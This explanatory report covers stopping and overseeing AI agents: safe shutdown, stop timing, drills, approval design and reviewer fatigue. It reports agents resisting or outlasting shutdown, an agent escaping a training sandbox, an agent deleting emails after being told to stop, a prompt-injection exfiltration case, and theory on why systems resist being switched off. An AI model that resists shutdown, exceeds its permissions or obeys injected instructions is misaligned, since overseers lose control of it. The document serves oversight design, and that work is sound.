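Some machines cannot safely stop suddenly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, warns that an immediate halt can be dangerous if a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something. It may be better for the robot to move to the least risky position, for example by setting down its load.

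Process plants face the same problem on a larger scale. A refinery holds materials that are hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction, and closing the wrong valve can release them. Trained operators therefore shut the refinery down in a set order. If they fail and a measurement crosses a limit, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves acts. Relief valves and physical barriers provide further protection. Plants are commonly designed to move towards a safe state when they lose power or a signal, so a cut cable does not leave them unprotected.

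Stopping an agent can leave tasks half done. Perez finds that rules requiring systems to stop in a safe state, such as the EU's, rarely define that state, so the deployer has to define it for each task.

For the invoice agent, revoking the bank credentials mid-batch resembles a category 0 stop. This is the right choice if the manager suspects fraud, although staff must then compare the bank's records with the ledger line by line. In a category 1 stop, the agent would take no new invoices, reach its safe state and then lose its credentials. This suits a minor fault, such as occasional duplicates. A category 2 stop would leave the agent idle with its access intact, which is convenient if the bank's website is down for an hour but reckless if the agent itself may be at fault.

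A controlled stop relies on the agent to carry out its last few steps correctly, and a faulty agent may not. The software around the agent can therefore set a deadline and revoke the agent's credentials if it has not finished within, for example, 20 seconds.

Programs commonly check for a stop order only at certain points in a task, called checkpoints. Galtea's *Cancel a job* documents how cancellation works in software that runs batches of AI jobs. A cancelled job that is still in the queue never runs. A job in progress stops starting new work at its next checkpoint, but the software does not undo what the job has already done. If the invoice agent checked for a stop order only between batches of 200 payments, it could make another 199 after the manager told it to stop.

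Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to halt cleanly. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the information these agents rely on may be hidden, delayed or out of date. An agent halted just after it clicks "pay" may have no record of whether the payment went through. Direct instructions to the bank's software are often easier to audit, but a single instruction can do more damage. Either way, the company can give each payment a unique reference number so the bank can reject a repeat.

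The stop must also reach anything the agent has started, including tasks it has scheduled for later. If the invoice agent has passed disputed invoices to another agent that writes to suppliers, stopping only the invoice agent won't stop the letters. Some effects continue even after every agent has stopped. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their output takes days to recover.

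Attackers can target the equipment that stops a system. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. An AI agent, and anyone who breaks into it, should therefore have no access to the software that stops the agent.

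Designers must also decide what happens if the control software fails. OpenAI's Control Room stops all model output in that case. This makes sense for research, where an hour's interruption probably harms nobody outside the company. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency calls might do better with a system that keeps running and sounds an alarm while staff take over.

### How long a stop takes

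Suppose a payments company runs agents that together make 200 payments a minute, averaging £400 each. One morning, they start paying the wrong accounts. The monitoring software takes 5 minutes to detect the fault, the duty manager takes 10 minutes to decide to halt the agents, and the switch takes 35 seconds. The switch time comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. It applies to OpenAI's internal research jobs, so a real payments system might be faster or slower.

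5 minutes + 10 minutes + 35 seconds = 935 seconds, or about 15.6 minutes

935 ÷ 60 × 200 ≈ 3,100 payments

3,100 × £400 ≈ £1.25 million

The switch accounts for less than 4 per cent of the time. Making it instantaneous would prevent about £47,000 in payments, while cutting the decision time from 10 minutes to 2 would prevent £640,000. If only one payment in fifty is wrong, about £25,000 is misdirected, but staff still have to check all 3,100 payments.

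OpenAI's targets also allow far more time for detection and decision than for the switch. In August 2026, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Including the 35-second switch, a stop that met these targets could still take just over an hour. In that time, the payments company would send about 12,100 payments worth £4.8 million.

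It matters much more if the switch doesn't work. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) also reports two and a half hours. At the payments company, 30,000 payments worth £12 million would go out during a delay that long.

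The five minutes for detection are also optimistic, because monitoring can miss a fault altogether. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. When monitoring misses a fault, nobody detects it until a supplier complains.

Faults that develop gradually may be easier to catch. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95 per cent of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. If an alert arrives before any wrong payment goes out, the company may lose nothing, even if the switch is slow.

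An alert also has to reach someone who will act on it. On the morning of Knight Capital's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they arrived.

The decision is often the easiest part to shorten, because the company can make much of it in advance. It could set the software to pause all payments, and then phone the duty manager, if more than ten payments in five minutes go to newly opened accounts. She would then decide whether to restart instead of whether to stop. OpenAI is moving in the same direction and, according to Axios, wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic pauses will cause more needless stops, so quick review is again needed.

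### Drills

If the payments company tests only its switch, the test covers less than 4 per cent of the time a stop takes. A full drill starts with a harmless but realistic fault and ends when the last payment has stopped and staff know exactly which payments were sent.

The organiser could create a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, then make the agents overpay it without warning the duty team. She would record the times at which the fault began, the alert went out, someone read it, the manager decided, the command took effect and the bank processed the last payment.

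Suppose the alert goes out after 4 minutes but sits unread in a shared inbox for 11. The manager then decides in 6 minutes, the switch takes 35 seconds, and the bank keeps processing queued payments for another 3 minutes. The total is 24 minutes and 35 seconds, 9 minutes longer than the company had assumed. The switch worked as planned. The easiest improvement is to send the alert to somebody's phone.

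A drill on a Tuesday morning doesn't show what would happen on a Sunday night, so the company should repeat the exercise at awkward times and with the usual decision-maker away. It should pay more attention to the worst result than to the average. Some drills should also try to make the stop fail. The organiser can disconnect the control software to see whether the agents halt, or have someone without authority give the order to see whether the system refuses it. Drills should also include false alarms, because staff need practice in recognising them.

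A drill on a live system can cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent, so the company might begin with a copy of the system and move to real payments only at a quiet hour and in small amounts. Some companies, such as Netflix, accept the risk. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, which randomly switches off the company's own servers during working hours so that engineers are available to find weaknesses.

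AI companies already test parts of the chain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to Axios. OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests that use its own models to attack its research environments. These tests are valuable, but they don't measure how quickly a tired manager decides. Deployers can't rely on published information either, because a review of thirty deployed agents, cited by Perez, found almost no disclosure about oversight or stop features.

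### Whether a system will accept being stopped

Some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or monitor them. Theoretical work helps explain when a system would have a reason to interfere and when it would have a reason to let people stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes a robot that aims only to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

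Suppose that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, and that switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1.

A faultless human would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

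½ × (1 − e) × 10 + ½ × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e.

This is greater than 1 when e is below 4/9, so the robot does better by deferring if the human is wrong less than about 44 per cent of the time.

The result depends heavily on the robot's uncertainty. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, where e is the human's error rate. Deferring is then worse than acting if the human errs more than about 4 per cent of the time. If the robot is completely certain, it cannot gain by deferring.

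The game also assumes that the robot shares the human's interests, that the human knows the action's value, apart from occasional errors, and that asking carries no penalty. Carey (2018) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that designers may give a robot a mistaken idea of what people could want. The robot may then be confident but wrong, with no incentive to defer when a stop is most needed. Today's agents also don't necessarily weigh their choices this way. The game is more useful for explaining why a system might accept a stop than for predicting whether a particular model will.

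*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how being stopped affects what a system learns through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside even on dry days. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

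A learning system is safely interruptible if interruptions don't affect what it learns in the long run, so that its behaviour comes to match the best behaviour in a world without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property because it estimates the value of each action as if the best available action will follow. Sarsa, a related method, lacks this property because its estimates depend on what actually happens next, including interruptions, but a small change makes it safely interruptible too.

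These proofs assume that the system keeps exploring all its options despite the interruptions, and they describe only what it would eventually learn given unlimited time. They also cover only what a system learns from interruptions, so the system could still have other reasons to avoid a stop. Many deployed agents don't learn while they work, but a developer may train the next model on records of their tasks. If the developer scores every halted task as a failure, the new model might learn to avoid whatever leads to a halt. Leaving halted tasks out of the training data would reduce that risk.

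In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2025) asks whether a system can pursue goals competently and still be neutral about its own shutdown. He proves three theorems showing that systems meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

As a simplified example, suppose that a system has consistent preferences and either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. It prefers paying more invoices to paying fewer, and it is indifferent between paying 100 and being shut down. It must then prefer paying 200 to being shut down, so when 200 invoices are waiting, it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. When only 50 are waiting, it prefers shutdown and has a reason to get someone to press the button. Changing the value of shutdown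 moves the point of indifference, but the system still has a reason to interfere on either side of it.

Patience makes the problem worse, because a system that cares more about future results will give up more now to control the shutdown button. The theorems don't apply to a system without consistent preferences, and a system that has them will leave the button alone if it would lose more than it gains by interfering. Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the system can compare every pair of outcomes. It would then have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, so it would have no reason to give up anything for either.

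Even an enormous penalty for disobeying a stop can't guarantee obedience. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that a large enough reward could outweigh any finite penalty. Obeying the stop must therefore take absolute priority over every other goal, and even then the surrounding software must be able to bring the system to a safe state. Perez also describes a proposal by Conitzer to build a system whose main goal is to be switched off. It would do useful work only while it was too weak to achieve that goal, and would shut itself down if it became able to defeat its controls. The scheme protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

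Anthropic tries to produce the right attitude through training. In its January 2026 constitution for general-access Claude models, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down. If the invoice agent ran on Claude and the finance manager ordered a halt, it could warn him that forty suppliers would be paid late and recommend finishing the batch, but it should then stop.

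Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without knowing it. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. In the constitution, Anthropic asks for a commitment that doesn't depend on Claude's confidence in its own judgement, which is a better answer to Carey's confident but mistaken robot. However, the constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and can't guarantee that it will.

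The wholesaler therefore also needs a stop that works without the agent's cooperation. The simplest one is probably a payment limit and a cut-off at the bank, controlled through a login the agent has never held.

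## Choosing where people approve or override

A payment limit at the bank will hold up some legitimate payments, and someone then has to decide whether to release them. The wholesaler similarly has to decide which of the agent's other actions should wait for a person's approval. If too few wait, the agent can do damage before anyone looks. Holding too many leads staff to approve them without reading, and the company then wrongly believes they have been checked.

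### What makes an action worth holding

Irreversible actions are the obvious candidates for human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's programming agent, Claude Code, sorts actions when it runs without asking permission each time. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder need none because the programmer can review and undo them. A second AI model checks most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, and can block them.

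For most agents, few actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8 per cent of almost a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible. But nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo. When an agent pays invoices, every payment is hard to reverse, so the wholesaler needs other criteria to shorten the list.

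A company can decide which actions need human approval by the size of the possible harm, provided it adds up small amounts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes simulated attacks in which splitting a payment into small pieces always worked when the software had no limit on the total, and never worked when it had one. The same limit would catch a clerk who splits an invoice to stay below the approval threshold.

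An ambiguous instruction also makes mistakes more likely. In an example from Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else. If the finance manager tells the invoice agent to "settle up with Harrison" and the company has two suppliers called Harrison, the agent should ask which one he means.

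Requiring approval can be a poor choice when there is little time to act. An ordinary invoice can usually wait. But if a bank's agent sees a thief emptying an account, waiting for approval may do more harm than a mistaken freeze, which the bank can lift. The agent should freeze the account at once and let a person override the freeze.

A rough calculation combines these considerations. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, d the probability that the reviewer notices, L the loss that the company could not recover afterwards, and c the cost of the review and the delay. Holding the action is worthwhile when

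p × d × L > c.

Suppose a $4,000 payment has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the company usually recovers three-quarters of a wrong payment, and the reviewer notices half of all errors. Review then saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $5 on average, well above the $1 cost of two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. For a $400 payment, the same review saves only 50 cents on average, which is less than it costs.

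The weak point is d because it depends on how many other payments the reviewer has to check. If a long queue cuts d from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, reviewing the $4,000 payment also saves only 50 cents. Each extra prompt therefore makes the others a little less useful.

### Four ways to involve a person

A person can approve each action before the system takes it, approve a plan, check a sample of finished work, or watch the system and interrupt it.

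| Arrangement | Where it works best | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A small number of serious, irreversible actions | The reviewer stops reading, or sees too little to judge |
| Approval of a plan | Long tasks that could go several ways | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan omits the harmful detail |
| Sampling afterwards | Many small actions that staff can correct | The money has gone by the time anyone looks |
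| Standing right to interrupt | Slow, visible work | Nobody is watching at the right moment |

A person who approves one action at a time may miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would fit the wholesaler. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to the company's outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

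Hossain and colleagues tested how much information reviewers need to see. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them harmful. With a short description of the action, people approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 per cent, and also adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. The last version rearranged the same information and stated the consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice records, and people approved 24 per cent of the harmful requests.

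The extra information clearly seems to have helped, but the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the last two versions differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Decisions also took longer with better screens, with the median rising from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the consequence, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92 per cent to 86 per cent.

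People are more likely to have a view on a plan than on the individual actions that carry it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. They also take plans more seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Plan approval can also miss problems in individual actions, because a sound plan to "pay all approved invoices" won't reveal that one invoice carries a fraudster's account number.

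Long tasks may also need checks partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places these checks to minimise the total time a task takes, including the time to find and redo faulty work. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, the model's checks cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

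A simplified version shows what determines the spacing. Suppose that a check takes c seconds, each step takes t seconds, and each step has a small probability q of going wrong. If a person checks every k steps, checking costs c/k seconds per step. An error wastes about k/2 steps on average before someone finds it, so redoing work costs about q × t × k/2 seconds per step. The total is lowest when

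k = √(2c/(qt)).

If a check and a step both take 20 seconds and 2 per cent of steps go wrong, k is √(40/0.4), or 10. If only 0.5 per cent go wrong, k is 20. Zhou and colleagues were designing for agents that failed most long tasks, so today's more reliable agents need fewer checks of this kind. However, the calculation only applies to errors that a person can fix by redoing the work. Redoing the work doesn't recover money sent to a thief, so a payment needs a check immediately beforehand, however reliable the agent is.

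Checking a random sample of an agent's actions afterwards takes little work and lets a company estimate how often the agent is wrong. If 1 per cent of payments are wrong and an auditor checks 20 at random each day, the chance that she finds at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. After five days, it is about 63 per cent. That is good enough for noticing that the agent has started making the same error repeatedly, but checking afterwards can't stop a particular payment.

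A right to interrupt takes almost no effort until someone uses it. It suits programming, where work often takes minutes and the programmer can restore an earlier version, but not payments, which may go through before the clerk has read the first line. Interrupting also works only if the agent obeys. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

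### Approval fatigue

People who face one prompt after another gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. Programmers who use agents know this approval fatigue well. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 announcement. Such high rates could mean that people have stopped reading the prompts, but if 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 per cent of them. To tell the difference, someone has to slip in a request that the reviewer ought to refuse.

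Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one, partway through a programming session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The AI model that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

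The model also blocked nearly all the commands that people refused. People caught only six that it let through, so requiring approval from both the model and a person would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers knew the code was not theirs, so they may have been less careful than at work. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent happened within the experiment, and it's hard to see how a commercial motive could explain it. The model does worse on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

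Self-reports are more flattering. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Still, they seem to direct their attention sensibly, since 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

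Others get rid of the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the problem in 80 of them. In 31 reports, a few of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, it might show a routine-looking command to run a script but not the script's contents.

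As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Most interruptions were for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing context or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

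Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of prompts can backfire. She had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those that an AI model referred to them. The third began by setting standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each of which could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

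The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who approved everything individually and 54 per cent for those with the AI filter. The rules themselves did little harm, because people set 81 per cent of them to "ask". But when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. It is unclear why they were more compliant than the other groups. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

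Some of the "unrequested" actions were also ones a reasonable person might welcome. Everyone in the third group who was asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight agreed. The experiment therefore measures how well people hold an agent to its instructions, which is not quite the same as how well they prevent harm. It still supports the warning in *Approve What, Exactly?* that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

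### Whether overrides improve decisions

Even an attentive reviewer may overrule the system when it is right, though many governments have assumed otherwise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents calling for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

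Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a US city who received an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. A court finds out whether a defendant would have misbehaved on release only if the judge releases him, so the researchers developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic details.

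Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff at a child-welfare hotline did better when a technical fault caused their risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Call workers' decisions generally moved closer to the tool's recommendations after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have been relying on something else, presumably the call and the family's records. This shows that people can catch a machine's errors when they have independent evidence, though it doesn't show whether their overrides were right on balance.

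Reviewers also have reasons to agree with a recommendation besides its accuracy, such as avoiding blame. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, perhaps because judges who follow it are less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. Similarly, a clerk reviewing an agent's proposals is more exposed to blame for a wrong override than for a wrong approval.

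A very good system can make its reviewers perform worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their own performance, with most of the gains coming from the more experienced recruiters. This doesn't justify buying a bad invoice agent, but reviewers who never see errors will probably stop checking for them.

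*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. This does not mean that they did worse than people working alone, as some popular accounts suggest. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

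These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks, so a general power to override them probably does more harm than it did then. But people still sometimes know things the system doesn't. The purchasing manager's override is valuable if, for example, a supplier told her yesterday that half the ovens arrived broken. If she has only the documents the agent has already read, she is more likely to resemble the 90 per cent of judges.

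### Making reviewers think

One response to inattention is to slow reviewers down. Psychologists distinguish quick, habitual judgement from slow, deliberate judgement. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people don't easily switch from one to the other in the middle of a task. They want developers to add friction at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice. Their position paper doesn't test these proposals.

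*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested some forms of friction with 199 people who answered questions about the nutritional content of meals. In one version, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. Compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than those who don't.

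Having people answer first probably works because it removes an anchor. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A pause that gives people nothing to do is harder to justify. In the chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues, many people took a longer wait as a sign that the system was thinking, so a clerk who watches a spinning icon for ten seconds might trust the result more. Designers should therefore give the clerk something to do during the wait.

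For a first payment to a new supplier, the screen could hide the account number on the invoice and ask the clerk to type in the one she obtained by phone, so that she can't approve the payment without checking. If the screen only had a box marked "I have reviewed this payment", she could tick it in half a second without looking at anything.

As with prompts, people get used to friction and look for ways round it. Ten extra seconds on each of 400 payments a day adds 67 minutes, while the same delay on 30 payments adds five. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts, because participants in an experiment answer a few dozen questions, while an accounts clerk may do the job for years.

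### Which payments should wait

Suppose that the wholesaler's agent makes 400 payments a day. The company could hold the following, counting each payment only once:

| Reason for holding the payment | Payments a day |
|---|---|
| The supplier is new or its bank details have changed | 6 |
| The amount exceeds $20,000, alone or with others to the same supplier that day | 11 |
| The invoice doesn't match the purchase order or delivery note | 9 |
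| The payment looks like a duplicate | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The first group is the most likely to include fraud, and losses there are hard to recover, so the clerk phones each supplier. She uses a number already on file or, if the supplier is new, one she has found independently. At five minutes each, the calls take half an hour. The other 24 decisions add 13 minutes if they take 33 seconds each, as they did for the people who saw consequences in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing all 400 payments at 33 seconds each would take 3 hours and 40 minutes.

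The shorter list may also stop more errors. If four of the 400 payments are wrong and the rules above hold three of them, a reviewer who catches three-quarters of the errors she sees will stop 2.25 a day on average. If all 400 payments wait and she catches only 14 per cent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, she will stop 0.56 a day. She would have to catch 56 per cent to match the short list.

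These catch rates come from different tasks, and the three-quarters rate may be too high for the clerk. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, which must have kept people alert, whereas only a tenth of the clerk's would be. The comparison still shows how far reviewers' attention can fall before checking everything becomes worse than checking a few things properly.

Each prompt should show the amount, the supplier's usual amount, the account's history and the reason for the hold, taken from the company's records rather than the agent's summary. An approval should cover only that amount and that account, so the agent has to ask again if either changes. The clerk should also be able to specify whether she is refusing one payment or all payments of that kind. Otherwise, the agent may try another route to the same result.

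The other 370 payments go out without approval, and an auditor checks 20 of them at random each day. If one of the 370 is wrong each day, she will find about one error a month. That is slow, but the company can learn from it whether its rules are missing something.

The company then has to watch the reviewer as well as the agent. The most direct way is to send the reviewer test payments with plausible faults, such as invoices from the dummy supplier used in the stop drills. If the company sends two a week for four weeks, a clerk who catches 80 per cent of faults will miss four or more of the eight only about 6 per cent of the time, so four misses are a good reason to investigate. The clerk should know that the tests exist, but not when they will come. The tests may also keep her alert by giving her errors to find.

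The ordinary logs give earlier and weaker signs:

- Her decisions take about four seconds each, whether the payment is a $900 reorder or a first payment of $60,000.
- She approves payments without opening the invoice.
- She refuses 1 per cent of held payments when audits suggest that 10 per cent are wrong.
- She catches errors in the first ten payments of the day but not in the last ten.
- She asks for more and more suppliers to be exempt from review.

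None of these signs proves much alone. An experienced clerk may recognise a familiar supplier in four seconds, and a low refusal rate may mean that the agent has improved. If several signs appear together, the first remedy is to shorten the queue, and the next is to change reviewers partway through the day. The company might also stop requiring her approval for a category of payments that she never refuses, but only after an auditor has checked some of them, because she may have been approving bad ones.

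## What the power to stop or override does to users' trust

The clerk's right to cancel a payment may also affect whether she is willing to use the agent. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with forecasting software, in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect program if they could change its answers.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to avoid it, even when they know it is more accurate than a person. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to reduce this aversion. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants knew that a statistical model could make the same predictions with an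 average error of 17.5 percentiles.

When one group had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, only 32 per cent chose the model's. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 per cent chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73 per cent chose it. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

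The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested how much control people needed to choose the model. When they couldn't change its forecasts, 47 per cent chose it, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent for 5 and 68 per cent for 2. Those who could adjust by up to 2 percentiles used only part of that, moving the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

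In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied. They were also more willing to give up control. In the second round, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been unable to adjust it.

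Forecasts were also more accurate when people's adjustments were limited than when they were unlimited. In the second round, people who could move the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the forecasts alone. Those who adjusted the forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model were off by 24.5. People had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

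Later studies support the main finding but show that its size varies. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74 per cent chose the model, compared with 51 per cent when they couldn't. Graphs showing how the model worked made little difference: 64 per cent chose it with them and 60 per cent without. However, with groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

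The power to adjust forecasts had a much smaller effect when the alternative to the algorithm was another person's forecast. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, told 292 people that the two sources were equally accurate. Even without the power to adjust, people chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and that power added only 7 percentage points. The small increase makes sense because people could adjust the human forecasts too. In a further study by Dietvorst and colleagues, being able to adjust another person's forecasts raised the share of people choosing them from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem to want some control over advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

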